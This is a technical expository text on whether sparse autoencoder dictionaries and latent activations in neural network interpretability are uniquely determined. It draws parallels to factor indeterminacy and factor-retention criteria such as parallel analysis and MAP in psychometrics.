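The theorems above mostly compare dictionaries that allow the same number of active directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also ask whether a different kind of dictionary, perhaps smaller or sparser, could do equally well. They start from a precise version of the strong linear representation hypothesis:

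f(x) = Az(x)

Here f(x) is the network's activation vector for input x, A is a dictionary of M directions of length 1, and z(x) lists the strengths of the features. No strength is negative, and at most K are non-zero on any input. The dictionary must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖, for some fixed γ > 0 and every vector v with at most 2K non-zero entries. Any alternative dictionary must satisfy the same condition, with its own maximum number of active directions in place of K.

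The theorem also needs a richness condition. For every set of K features, there must be inputs that use exactly those features, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. The table shows which other dictionaries can reproduce f(x) exactly on every input when this condition holds.

| Most directions active on any input | Fewer than M directions | Exactly M directions | More than M directions |
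|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than K | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| K | Impossible | Only A | Not excluded |
| K + 1 to 2K − 1 | Impossible | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| 2K or more | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

Peng and colleagues call a rival dictionary efficient if it has fewer than K active directions, if it has M directions and K active, as A does, or if it has fewer than M directions and fewer than 2K active. A is the only efficient dictionary, up to the order of its directions. A dictionary with fewer than M directions can still be exact, but on some input it must use at least 2K of them.

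The three lines on the page show where the doubling comes from. If the directions point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and each input uses one of them, then M is 3 and K is 1. We can drop the middle direction because it is the sum of the other two, but an input that used it then needs both.

The proof begins with the inputs that use a given set of K features. By the richness condition, these inputs fill a K-dimensional subspace. The rival has finitely many combinations of directions, and finitely many smaller subspaces cannot cover a larger one, so the span of a single combination must contain the whole subspace. The rival therefore needs at least K active directions. If it has exactly M directions and K active, intersecting the subspaces shows that the rival is A.

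To rule out a smaller rival, Peng and colleagues link each direction in A to the rival directions needed to build it. Any group of up to 2K directions in A links to at least as many in the rival, because the group is independent. If the rival uses fewer than 2K at a time, any group of up to K directions in A links to fewer than 2K. A new lemma shows that, given these two facts, a group of any size in A links to at least as many directions in the rival. By Hall's marriage theorem, each direction in A can then be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival has at least M directions. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and verified the results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

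For typical dictionaries, a smaller rival needs even more active directions. Peng and colleagues prove that for almost every dictionary A with M directions in d dimensions, where M > d, a smaller rival with M′ directions (also more than d) needs at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M active on some input. If a layer with 768 dimensions had 49,152 atomic features, a dictionary one-fifth smaller would need at least 155 active directions on some input, even if the atomic dictionary never used more than 40.

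The theorem is directly relevant to atomicity. A dictionary with separate directions for "red", "circle" and "red circle" is not a valid rival when K is 2 or more, because the three directions are linearly dependent. The nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes needed fewer active latents than the six-latent one only because the strengths of colour and shape never varied. If they vary enough for the red circles to fill a plane, a single direction cannot reconstruct them all.

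However, K and 2K are limits for the worst input, while an SAE's sparsity penalty depends on the average. A dictionary that leaves out one rare feature might need 2K active latents only on the few inputs where that feature occurs. This would barely raise the average penalty, so training could produce such a dictionary even though it is inefficient by the theorem's standard.

### Checking the premises against real networks

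The first premise is that activation vectors are exact sums. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues tested this on a vision model in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). They compared the model's activations for an image of an elephant and a pink ball with the sum of its activations for separate images of the elephant and the ball. Over ten such examples, the sum resembled the activations for the combined image far more than the activations for the separate images did. Raw pixels did not show this pattern. This supports approximate addition, but the theorem requires exact equality for every input.

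Another known weakness of pure addition is that it doesn't record which features belong to the same object. If a network only added up its features for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", a blue triangle with a red square would give the same vector as a blue square with a red triangle. A network that can tell these scenes apart might have further features for the combinations, which the theorem allows, or it might use a representation that is not a sum of fixed directions. Curved representations, such as the circle of weekdays, also raise doubt about whether networks only add fixed directions.

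The second premise is that no input uses more than K features. Nobody has measured K for a language model, since the number of active latents in an SAE depends on the researchers' settings. The size of K matters because randomly chosen directions satisfy the restricted isometry property only if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times K log(M/K). For M = 49,152 features, K log(M/K) is about 285 if K is 40 and about 1,100 if K is 200. A layer with 768 dimensions could therefore meet this condition for K = 40 if the constant is below about 2.7, but for K = 200 only if it is below about 0.7.

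Richness is not literally true, because some combinations of features never occur. For example, no text is written entirely in French and entirely in Chinese. Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker condition is enough to prove uniqueness among dictionaries with the same limit on active directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a similar condition on pairs of inputs. For every feature, two randomly chosen inputs must have some chance of sharing that feature and no other. Neither result covers rival dictionaries that use between K + 1 and 2K − 1 directions at a time. The proof for those rivals relies on every combination occurring.

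Even the weaker conditions fail for features that always occur together. If two features are never active separately, exact reconstruction can at best identify the plane they span. One-way dependence is more common. Every poodle is a dog, so a feature for poodles may never be active without one for dogs. If the two have strengths t and s, we can write

s·a_dog + t·a_poodle = (s + t)·a_dog + t·(a_poodle − a_dog)

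The same two latents are active on the same inputs, and the sum is unchanged. But if the original directions were at right angles, the new poodle direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the old one. Peng and colleagues point out that each feature is active on the same inputs in such versions. A researcher can therefore use either version to find texts that mention poodles, but subtracting the poodle direction to remove the feature will give different results, because the new direction also contains a negative amount of "dog".

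Finally, SAEs do not reconstruct activations exactly. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on the same data must have nearly the same dictionaries and latent activations if the reconstruction error is small on almost every input, the active directions are distinct enough, the features occur in varied combinations, and their strengths vary. Their bound on the difference shrinks to zero only as the error does. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, a standard SAE with 40 active latents had a mean squared error of 0.166 for vectors of length 1. That is a typical error of about 0.41, easily large enough for two SAEs to describe the same activations differently.

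They also prove that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Two SAEs could therefore have the same dictionary directions but identify different features in the same text.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could read such a strong theorem as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, since in practice SAEs give different dictionaries in different settings. They reply with another theorem, the recovery principle, which predicts that even dictionaries that are too small contain the most common atomic features.

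### What training finds

A unique best dictionary is of little use if training doesn't find it. Hillar and Sommer left open when training converges, and an SAE's loss has many points where training can get stuck. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a very small example in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together, and an SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The best solution gives each feature its own latent and has no error. But the SAE may instead use its first latent for both features, with an activation of 1 and the decoder direction (½, ½), while its second latent never activates. It then reconstructs each feature as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½.

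Changing the decoder alone cannot lower the loss, because (½, ½) is already the best compromise between the two features. Changing only the first latent's activations cannot lower it either, because 1 is already the best multiple of (½, ½) for both features. The second latent is never active, so it receives no gradient. Gradient descent can therefore stay at this solution indefinitely, with one latent responding to two unrelated features.

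Tang and colleagues prove that such traps are common. If an encoder can divide the features among its latents so that at least one latent gets several, training can stop at a corresponding point where the error is above zero. One remedy is to restart latents that never activate. When they did this with an SAE for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower than without the restarts, so the ordinary training run had not reached the best solution.

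Tang and colleagues also tested several kinds of SAE on artificial data built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. The data contained 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each absent 99% of the time, and the SAEs had 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a similarity to it above 0.95. An SAE that kept only its k largest activations recovered 85% of the features. One that replaced negative activations with zero and used a sparsity penalty recovered none, and its best matches had an average similarity of only 0.21. The true features were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the method.

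A low loss does not prove that an SAE has recovered the true directions either. In another of their artificial examples, an SAE reached almost zero reconstruction error even though none of its directions matched the four true ones. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, which also require a strict limit on the number of active directions.

The encoder can be an obstacle even when the dictionary is good. A standard SAE computes all its activations in one simple step, but finding the sparsest description of a vector is a hard search problem. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such encoders cannot always find the best activations. Nelson and colleagues measured the effect on noiseless artificial data with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions. They trained SAEs that allowed negative activations, with a penalty for directions that were too similar, and compared pairs of training runs.

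The dictionaries from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 after matching. But of all the latents active in either run on a given input, only 49% were active in both. When Nelson and colleagues used a slower search algorithm to compute activations from the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 91%. So the dictionaries nearly determined the activations, but the encoders computed them inaccurately. With an encoder that refined its estimate of the activations in five steps, the overlap reached 99.7% and the dictionaries' similarity rose to 0.999.

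On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues got the lowest reconstruction error of any design they tried with the five-step encoder, but its runs agreed with each other less than the simple encoder's did. They conclude that the training process is the main remaining obstacle. That is plausible, but their artificial data had a true dictionary, and nobody knows whether Pythia's activations do. If several dictionaries fit those activations equally well, better encoders could lower the error without making the runs agree.

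### Starting from the training task

So far, f(x) = Az(x) has been an assumption about activations. Klindt and colleagues try to derive it from what the network learned to do. They assume that a list of underlying variables, such as which objects are present in a scene, generates each input through a complicated but reversible process. According to a 2024 theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues, a network that classifies such inputs as well as possible must undo most of that process, leaving activations that are a linear function of the underlying variables.

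This leaves an unknown linear map, which could mix the variables much as a rotation mixes factors. Klindt and colleagues propose to undo the mixing with sparse coding, relying on Hillar and Sommer's theorem. If both steps worked, the canonical features would be the variables that generated the data. Two networks that solved the same task perfectly would share these features, even if they represented them along different directions.

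So far, the two steps rest on conflicting assumptions. The classification theorem assumes that the layer has exactly as many dimensions as there are underlying variables, but under superposition it has fewer. The theorem also assumes that the variables lie on a sphere, where typically all of them are non-zero, while sparse coding needs most of them to be zero. Klindt and colleagues state both limitations and add that variables such as an object's orientation may not fit a flat space.

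The theorem also requires the network to reach the lowest possible training loss, which real training does not guarantee. It assumes that one particular set of variables generated the data, an assumption Klindt and colleagues call controversial. For photographs of simple scenes, plausible variables include the objects and their colours. It is much less clear which variables would have generated everything people have written.

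## Why factor scores stay undetermined when the loadings are known

Even if researchers agreed on a dictionary, they would still have to work out which of its features are present in a given input. The corresponding task in factor analysis, finding each person's factor scores, has no unique answer even when the loadings are known exactly. Psychometricians call this factor indeterminacy, and choosing a rotation does not remove it.

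### Two factors for the same tests

Suppose three tests share one factor, and each has a loading of 0.5. For every person, the model gives three equations:

xⱼ = 0.5ξ + εⱼ, for j = 1, 2, 3

The factor and the three remainders make four unknowns. If Ann scores 1 on every test (one standard deviation above the mean), a factor score of 2 with remainders of 0 fits her results, but so does a factor score of 0 with remainders of 1. In general, there are only p test scores to determine the values of m factors and p remainders.

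The model also requires that, across the whole population, the factor have variance 1 and the factor and the remainders all be uncorrelated with one another. These conditions narrow the choice, but infinitely many solutions remain, and two of them are easy to construct.

We start with the best estimate of the factor that the tests allow. With these loadings, it is simply the average of the three scores. Its variance is only 0.5, so it differs too little between people to be the factor itself. To make up the difference, we toss a coin for each person and let u be 0.71 for heads and −0.71 for tails. This gives u a variance of 0.5 and no correlation with the tests. Now we can define two factors:

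ξ′ = average + u

ξ″ = average − u

Both factors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each test, as the loadings require. Subtracting half of either factor from each test score leaves remainders with variance 0.75 that are uncorrelated with one another and with that factor. Both factors therefore meet every condition, yet the correlation between them is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Suppose that Ann's coin comes up tails, and that Ben, who scores 0.5 on every test, gets heads.

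| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each test | 1 | 0.5 |
| ξ′ | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Remainder on each test, using ξ′ | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| ξ″ | 1.71 | −0.21 |
| Remainder on each test, using ξ″ | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Ben is well ahead of Ann on ξ′ and well behind her on ξ″, and either factor reproduces both people's test scores exactly.

If the model also requires a normally distributed factor, we can draw u from a bell curve instead of tossing coins. Otherwise the shape of u is free, and the choice can greatly change what the factor implies. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, builds two factors for the same four tests, one with a symmetric u and one with a strongly skewed u. If the factor stands for an ability, the skewed version implies that a small group of people have an exceptional amount of it, while the symmetric version implies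 no such group.

Any variable that is uncorrelated with the tests can serve as u, not just random noise. If height were uncorrelated with our three tests, we could rescale it and use it as u. The "ability" score formed by adding u would then have a correlation of 0.71 with height, and the one formed by subtracting u would have a correlation of −0.71. So a psychologist who knows the loadings exactly still does not know how the factor relates to anything outside the tests.

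The average of the three tests cannot be the factor, even after it is multiplied by 1.41 to give it variance 1. The remainder of each test, the part that the factor fails to predict, would then be the test's deviation from the person's average, and the three deviations always add up to zero. They are therefore correlated with one another, but in the model they must be uncorrelated. Johnson proves that no weighted sum of the tests can be a common factor. In our example, the factor and the remainders are four uncorrelated variables, and weighted sums of three test scores can produce at most three.

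Analysts can get determinate scores by dropping the requirement that the remainders be uncorrelated. Component analysis does this, as Steiger explains in *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s*. A component is a weighted sum of the tests, so it can be calculated from them, but it leaves some of the correlation between the tests unexplained. Spearman had posited *g* to explain all of the correlation between the tests.

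### How far apart the rivals can be

The loadings determine how much the rival factors can differ. For a single factor, we add up one term for each test:

S = Σ λ² / (1 − λ²)

Each term divides the variance that a test shares with the factor by the variance of its own remainder. The squared correlation between the best estimate and the factor is then

ρ² = S / (1 + S)

The best estimate has variance ρ², so u must have variance 1 − ρ² to bring the total to 1. Two possible sets of factor scores differ most when one adds u to the best estimate and the other subtracts the same u. Their correlation is then ρ² − (1 − ρ²), or 2ρ² − 1. Louis Guttman proposed this minimum correlation in 1955 as a measure of indeterminacy.

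In Peeters's geometric description, variables are arrows, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is their correlation. The rival factors form a cone around the best estimate. When ρ is 0.71, each rival is 45 degrees from the estimate, so rivals on opposite sides of the cone are at right angles and therefore uncorrelated.

With loadings of 0.5, each test adds 0.25/0.75, or one third, to S.

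| Tests with a loading of 0.5 | S | ρ² | Correlation of estimate and factor | Lowest correlation between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Raising the minimum to 0.9 would take 57 such tests. Stronger loadings raise the minimum more than extra tests do. A test with a loading of 0.9 adds about 4.3 to S, as much as 13 tests with loadings of 0.5. The vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzle tests from the first section, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, together give a minimum of 0.75. Testing more people would not raise the minimum, because the formula already assumes the loadings are known.

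In *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory*, Ward shows that for interchangeable tests ρ² equals the reliability of the total score, a statistic psychologists routinely report. Many would be content with a reliability of 0.80, but at that level two rival sets of factor scores can correlate as low as 0.60. Ward recommends at least six to eight items per scale, and preferably more. With loadings of 0.5, rival scores can still correlate as low as 0.33 for six items and 0.45 for eight.

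Johnson gives a more alarming figure, but it probably assumes too low a ρ for a large battery of tests. Many correlations in intelligence research lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and if ρ were in that range, the lowest correlation between rival versions of the factor would be between −0.82 and −0.28. People who scored high on one version would then tend to score low on the other. But ρ measures how well the whole battery predicts the factor, so it is at least as high as the largest loading and should be well above the typical correlation between two measures.

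### The dispute over what this means

Wilson tried to explain the problem to Spearman at a dinner at Harvard, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow him. He kept trying in letters, in his 1928 review of *The Abilities of Man*, and in papers over the following decade.

In the early 1930s, the mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio produced results that both sides could use. He split *g* into a part that the tests determine and a part that they do not. He could construct different versions of *g* by changing the undetermined part, but he also showed that this part vanishes as the number of tests grows to infinity.

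Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930’s and the 1970’s Some Interesting Parallels*, found that psychologists then largely forgot about factor indeterminacy as methods with several factors became popular, and that the debate of the 1970s repeated many of the earlier arguments. Guttman had extended the analysis to correlated factors in 1955, but Peter Schönemann, working with Ming-Mei Wang and with Steiger, revived the controversy.

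Schönemann and Steiger accepted the constructed variables as legitimate factors. They argued that if infinitely many variables satisfy the model, a common factor contains an arbitrary part, and that researchers who want scores for individual people should consider using components instead.

McDonald (1974) argued in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy* that there is only one factor, even though we cannot observe its values. He called it "uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate". On this view, Guttman's measure compares the factor with alternatives that are not part of the theory, and the right measure is the older one, the correlation between the factor and its best estimate. For our three tests, McDonald would therefore report 0.71 where Guttman would report 0. McDonald did not find such results disturbing.

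In the 1980s the British statistician David Bartholomew put a similar view in terms of probability. He treated a person's factor score as a random quantity with a posterior distribution, meaning its distribution once we know the person's test scores. For Ann, this is a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 0.5, so her factor score has a 95% chance of lying between −0.39 and 2.39. If Bartholomew is right, indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty, and psychologists can deal with it by reporting the range.

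The two views were debated in 1996 in a special issue of *Multivariate Behavioral Research* built around a paper by Michael Maraun. Peeters calls the issue the last broad treatment of the problem in psychometrics. Maraun argued that the model's equations are the only criterion for whether a variable is a common factor of a set of tests, and that infinitely many variables meet it. In his view, people who speak of a single factor with unknown values have added an idea of hidden causes that is not in the equations. If Maraun is right, "Ann's score on the factor" does not refer to any particular number, so it makes no sense to give a range of plausible values for it.

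One critic replied that the same reasoning would invalidate almost all psychological measurement, including item response theory, the family of models behind many standardized exams. The critic proposed defining a factor by a domain of behaviour that the tests sample. Ann's factor score would then be the result we approach by testing her on more and more of the domain. This uses Piaggio's limit, but it requires psychologists to say what belongs to the domain, and the critic conceded that they seldom think their concepts through well enough to do that.

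Steiger had already attacked an earlier form of this defence. He argued that it is circular to assume that the factors in today's tests will persist through an infinite series of future tests, because nobody has seen those tests. If the next study confirms the old loadings, the factor is exactly as determinate as that study's tests make it. If the study does not confirm them, the analyst can always say that the new tests came from the wrong domain.

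Johnson illustrates the difficulty with four tests of mental rotation, the ability to imagine how an object looks after turning. Suppose we add a fifth test that asks people to work out where they are after following directions through a town. The new factor may still represent mental rotation, measured more precisely, or it may represent a broader spatial ability. If it is broader, the fifth test has changed what the factor represents instead of reducing the indeterminacy. There may be no fact about which of these has happened.

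All parties accept the formulas. They disagree about whether anything outside the model makes one of the rival factors correct, and that depends on the case. In Steiger's example of house fire records, the number of fire trucks correlates with the damage because both depend on the size of the fire. An analyst who had only these records could construct any number of factors, but each fire had an actual size that someone at the scene could have measured. Bartholomew's description fits this case, since there is a true value and the records leave it uncertain. We have no such independent measurement of *g*, so Maraun's objection is much harder to answer there.

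Most applied researchers ignore factor indeterminacy. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) proposes that they treat it as physicists treat instrument uncertainty, which they report with every measurement. The paper also argues that indeterminacy threatens the validity of psychological tests, because it blurs the link between a factor and the concept it is supposed to measure.

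### Three facets and a limit

Peeters distinguishes three facets of indeterminacy, and our three tests show all of them:

- **Uncertainty.** The average of the three scores misses the factor by a mean squared error of 0.5.
- **Distributional deviance.** The average does not behave as the model says the factor should, since its variance is 0.5 instead of 1.
- **Non-uniqueness.** Adding u repairs the variance, but there are infinitely many ways to choose u.

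He proves that all three disappear when ρ reaches 1 and that none disappears earlier. This is also his answer to Bartholomew. A posterior distribution describes the uncertainty correctly, but its centre is still the average, which does not satisfy the model.

Peeters then connects indeterminacy with posterior collapse, a familiar problem in machine learning that affects variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder is a network that encodes each input as a probability distribution over unobserved variables. Training penalizes distributions that differ from a fixed starting distribution, the prior. Posterior collapse occurs when the network returns the prior for every input, so that the unobserved variables carry no information about the input. Researchers have variously blamed the training objective, poor local optima and networks that are too flexible.

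In the factor model, the posterior can collapse even though we can calculate it exactly. With one factor, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + S). If the tests hardly depend on the factor, S is close to 0, so the variance is close to 1, the estimate is close to 0 for everybody, and each person's posterior is nearly the same as the prior. Collapse can therefore occur without any fault in training. Peeters concludes that collapse is a property of such models and not of the way people train them, but this goes further than the argument allows, because a network may also collapse because of its training even when the data contain a strong signal.

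Peeters expects the problem to get worse in models that stack several layers of factors. If 30 tests measure six factors, and a general factor lies behind those six, the general factor has only six indicators, which are themselves estimates. He therefore recommends a single layer of factors, followed by layers that the network computes directly from those factors.

Indeterminacy shrinks towards zero as the number of observed variables grows. With loadings of 0.5, each new test adds 1/3 to S, so ρ² approaches 1 and the rival factor scores converge. Peeters proves that this happens for any fixed number of factors, whatever their distribution, as long as each factor affects a fixed share of the variables and its effects do not fade towards zero. He concludes that the factor model may be unsuitable for ordinary questionnaires but works well for data with hundreds or thousands of variables, such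 as high-resolution images. When the model describes such data adequately, he is willing to treat its factors as real.

Steiger's charge of circularity also applies to this limit, which assumes that new variables keep measuring the old factors. Peeters offers a partial check using only the existing data. If the model holds and the factors are nearly determinate, any two variables should be almost uncorrelated once we hold all the others constant. Data that fail this check do not fit the model or do not determine its factors well, but passing does not prove that they do both.

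Thurstone's simple structure can also make factors less determinate, because a zero loading adds nothing to S. If 30 tests with loadings of 0.5 all share one factor, the minimum correlation between rival sets of scores is 0.82. If the tests instead form three groups of ten, each with its own uncorrelated factor, the minimum falls to 0.54. For this reason, Peeters prefers not to force loadings to zero during estimation, and to rotate them towards simple structure afterwards.

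### From factor scores to latent activations

An SAE has no separate noise term for each entry of the activation vector, so the argument about remainders does not apply to it. Its activations can still be non-unique because its dictionary contains more directions than the vector has entries.

In the earlier example of three directions in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the middle direction is the sum of the outer two. The activations (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) therefore produce the same vector, and so does any weighted average of them, such as (1.5, 0.5, 0.5).

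The three sets of activations have sums of 3, 2 and 2.5, so the sparsity penalty favours (1, 1, 0). But (2, 0, 1) also has just two active latents, and we can't rule out from the vector alone that the network used those two.

Sparsity does more to determine the activations when there are more dimensions. If the dictionary meets the spark condition from the previous section, two different descriptions with at most k active latents each cannot produce the same vector. Any change to an SAE's activations that left the vector the same would have to involve more than 2k latents, so the new description would have more than k active. Factor scores have no such constraint, so a psychologist can add a coin toss to everyone's score without violating the model.

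However, the sparsest description can be wrong when features are too crowded. In the pentagon of five features from the first section, two features that are not neighbours, each with strength 1, add up to a vector that points exactly along the feature between them, with length about 0.62. The sparsest description of that vector uses only this middle feature, which is absent from the input, and omits the two that are present.

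Overcomplete independent component analysis (ICA) deals with more sources than observed variables. If the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, and no two of them share a direction, enough data determine the directions up to order, sign and scale, but not the sources' activations. Suppose two microphones record three people talking. A long recording can reveal how strongly each voice reaches each microphone, but at any moment there are only two readings for three voices. If the people seldom talk at the same time, a listener can usually work out who is speaking. Researchers using SAEs rely on features being sparse in the same way.

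Peeters' limit offers no reassurance under superposition. Superposition exceeds his cap on the number of factors, and the limit also requires that number to stay fixed as the number of variables grows. A wider layer does not meet this requirement if it also stores more features.

Without the sparsity assumption, a layer would determine its features very poorly. A layer of GPT-2 Small has 768 entries, which can account for no more than 768 uncorrelated variables. If the features are uncorrelated, their values of ρ² therefore add up to at most 768. With 49,152 features, the average ρ² is at most 1/64. Guttman's minimum would then average about −0.97, so a typical feature would have a rival that was almost its exact opposite. Any better knowledge of the features has to come from assuming that few of them are active at once.

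An SAE's encoder can miss the sparsest description even when it is unique. A standard encoder takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each latent and activates the latent if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose that every input uses exactly one of the three directions in the plane, with a strength between 1 and 2. Each vector then lies along one of the directions, so the right description is obvious. But no choice of weights and threshold makes the middle latent activate on exactly the inputs that use the middle direction.

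The middle latent has to stay off when an outer direction has strength 2, so its weighted sum for that input can be at most the threshold. At strength 1, the weighted sum for either outer direction is half as large, so it is at most half the threshold. The middle direction is the sum of the outer two, so its own weighted sum at strength 1 is at most the whole threshold, and the latent stays off when it should be on. (This assumes a positive threshold. A threshold of zero or below fails too, because the two outer sums would each have to be at or below it, and adding them could not bring the total above it.)

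An SAE that keeps only the latent with the largest weighted sum handles this case correctly. If its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder, the correct latent's sum is at least twice as large as any other. But when several features are active, they can together produce a large sum for a latent whose feature is absent, as in the pentagon. Finding the best description may then require searching through combinations of latents, which is why Nelson and colleagues' slower algorithm got more consistent activations from the same dictionaries.

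Such a search can reveal when an encoder has missed a sparser or more accurate description. A miss can't be detected from the encoder's output alone, which is a single exact number for each latent either way. The average of Ann's three test scores is also an exact number, but its correlation with any factor it might estimate is only 0.71.

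## How many factors or latents to keep

The formulas for factor indeterminacy treat the number of factors as known, but in practice the analyst has to choose it. Anyone who trains an SAE likewise has to choose the size of the dictionary and how many latents may be active at once. Changing these numbers also changes the factors or latents that remain.

### Four retention criteria

Psychologists call a rule for choosing the number of factors a retention criterion. Most criteria start from the eigenvalues of the correlation table. When every test is scaled to have variance 1, each eigenvalue is the variance of one principal component. The first component is the weighted sum of the tests that has the largest variance when the squared weights must add up to 1. The second has the largest variance among such sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Eight tests have eight components, and their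 eigenvalues add up to 8.

Suppose eight tests give the eigenvalues in the table. The bottom row shows the first three eigenvalues of random data, because one of the criteria requires them.

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Random data | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.12 | | | | | |

**Eigenvalues above one.** Henry Kaiser argued in 1960 for keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because any other component has no more variance than a single test. This rule keeps three factors here. However, if eight tests were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 in an infinite population, but in a sample some tests would correlate by chance, pushing some eigenvalues above 1 and others below. The random data in the table contain no factors, yet the rule would keep at least three.

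In 1966 Raymond Cattell proposed the **scree plot**, in which analysts plot the eigenvalues in order and look for the elbow, where a steep fall turns into a gentle slope. Here the eigenvalue drops by 1.3 after the first component and by at most 0.25 after any other, so most analysts would keep one factor. But people have to judge the elbow by eye. O'Connor (2000) notes in *SPSS and SAS programs for determining the number of components* that some plots have no clear elbow or more than one, and that even experts often disagree.

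**Parallel analysis.** In 1965 John Horn proposed comparing the real eigenvalues with those that chance would produce. The analyst generates many sets of random numbers with as many people and tests as the real data, calculates each set's eigenvalues, and averages the first eigenvalues, the second, and so on. Many analysts now use the 95th percentile instead of the average. The analyst keeps components as long as their eigenvalues exceed the matching random ones. In the example, 2.6 exceeds 1.35 and 1.3 exceeds 1.22, but 1.05 is below 1.12, so the analyst keeps two factors. In Horn's own example, with 65 variables and 297 people, 16 eigenvalues were above 1 but only 9 were above the random values.

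The number of factors that parallel analysis keeps depends on the sample size. Random eigenvalues approach 1 as the number of people grows, and their distance from 1 is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number. With about six times as many people, the third random eigenvalue would fall from 1.12 to 1.05. With even more people, parallel analysis would keep the third factor if its eigenvalue stayed the same.

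The comparison is also strictly valid only for the first factor, because the random data contain no factors. Once a real factor has taken 2.6 of the total of 8, the other seven eigenvalues average 0.77, compared with 0.95 in the random data. A weak second factor therefore has to pass a threshold that is too high. Revised versions of the method generate comparison data that contain the factors kept so far.

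**Minimum average partial (MAP).** Velicer (1976), in *Determining the Number of Components from the Matrix of Partial Correlations*, proposed looking at the correlations that remain after removing components. The analyst subtracts the first m components from all p tests, calculates the correlation r* between what is left of each pair of tests, and averages the squares:

f_m = Σ r*ᵢⱼ² / p(p − 1)

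The sum runs over all i ≠ j. The best m is the one with the smallest average. If the original correlations have a smaller average than any of these, the analyst keeps no components.

Removing a component that several tests share lowers the average correlation, because that component made them correlate. A component that belongs mainly to one test explains no correlations, but removing it takes away most of that test's variance, so the small correlations that remain become large relative to the variance left.

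The average must eventually rise. Once m components are removed, the remainders of the p tests span only p − m dimensions, so they cannot all be uncorrelated, and f_m is at least m/((p − m)(p − 1)). For eight tests, this minimum is 0.02 after one component, 0.05 after two and 0.09 after three. In our example, the average squared correlation before any removal is 0.063 (the sum of the squared eigenvalues, minus 8, divided by 56). Removing three or more components would leave a higher average than that, so MAP keeps at most two factors. The eigenvalues alone don't determine whether it keeps two, one or none.

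In 1986 William Zwick and Velicer tested these four criteria, and a significance test by Maurice Bartlett, on simulated data with a known number of components. They built 48 correlation tables that differed in such things as the number of tests and the strength of the loadings. From each table they drew five samples at each of two sample sizes, 480 in all. Parallel analysis gave the right number in 92% of cases, MAP in 84%, the scree plot in 57%, Bartlett's test in 30% and the eigenvalues-above-one rule in 22%. The eigenvalue rule tended to keep far too many components, but it long remained the default in popular statistical software.

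O'Connor recommends using both parallel analysis and MAP, the two best methods, because when they err, parallel analysis tends to keep too many components and MAP too few. For a classic set of eight body measurements from 305 children, both methods keep two components.

### Too few, too many, and the personality factors

Keeping too few factors forces separate ones to merge. Tom Swift's "compactness", which combined the thickness and width of his metal boxes, was partly a result of this. Keeping too many can split a factor or add trivial factors with only one or two high loadings, which researchers may take too seriously. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) warn that either mistake can make the factors unstable and hard to interpret. But in simulations published in 1996, James Wood and colleagues found that the loadings of the true factors usually contained much less error when analysts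 kept too many factors than too few.

Personality researchers disagree about how many factors to keep, and the criteria cannot settle the disagreement. Most psychologists in the field use five factors: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee argue for a sixth, honesty-humility. The evidence on both sides comes largely from studies in which people rate themselves or others on hundreds of adjectives. In 2004 Ashton, Lee and colleagues reported that six similar factors appeared in seven languages. But in 2010 Boele de Raad and colleagues compared 14 sets of adjectives and found that only three factors recurred fully across languages.

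Parallel analysis would not resolve this, because the psychologists disagree about which factors are broad and stable enough to matter, and comparing the data with random data cannot show that. A list of several hundred adjectives contains many small groups of near-synonyms, such as "punctual" and "prompt". In a large sample, these groups would probably also produce factors stronger than chance, so the method would keep many more than six.

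Eigenvalues also depend on which tests are included. If two tests with loadings of 0.5 measure a factor that affects no other test, the factor's eigenvalue is 1.25. With six such tests, it is 2.25. A personality researcher who adds more words for honesty can therefore turn a minor factor into a major one without any change in people's personalities.

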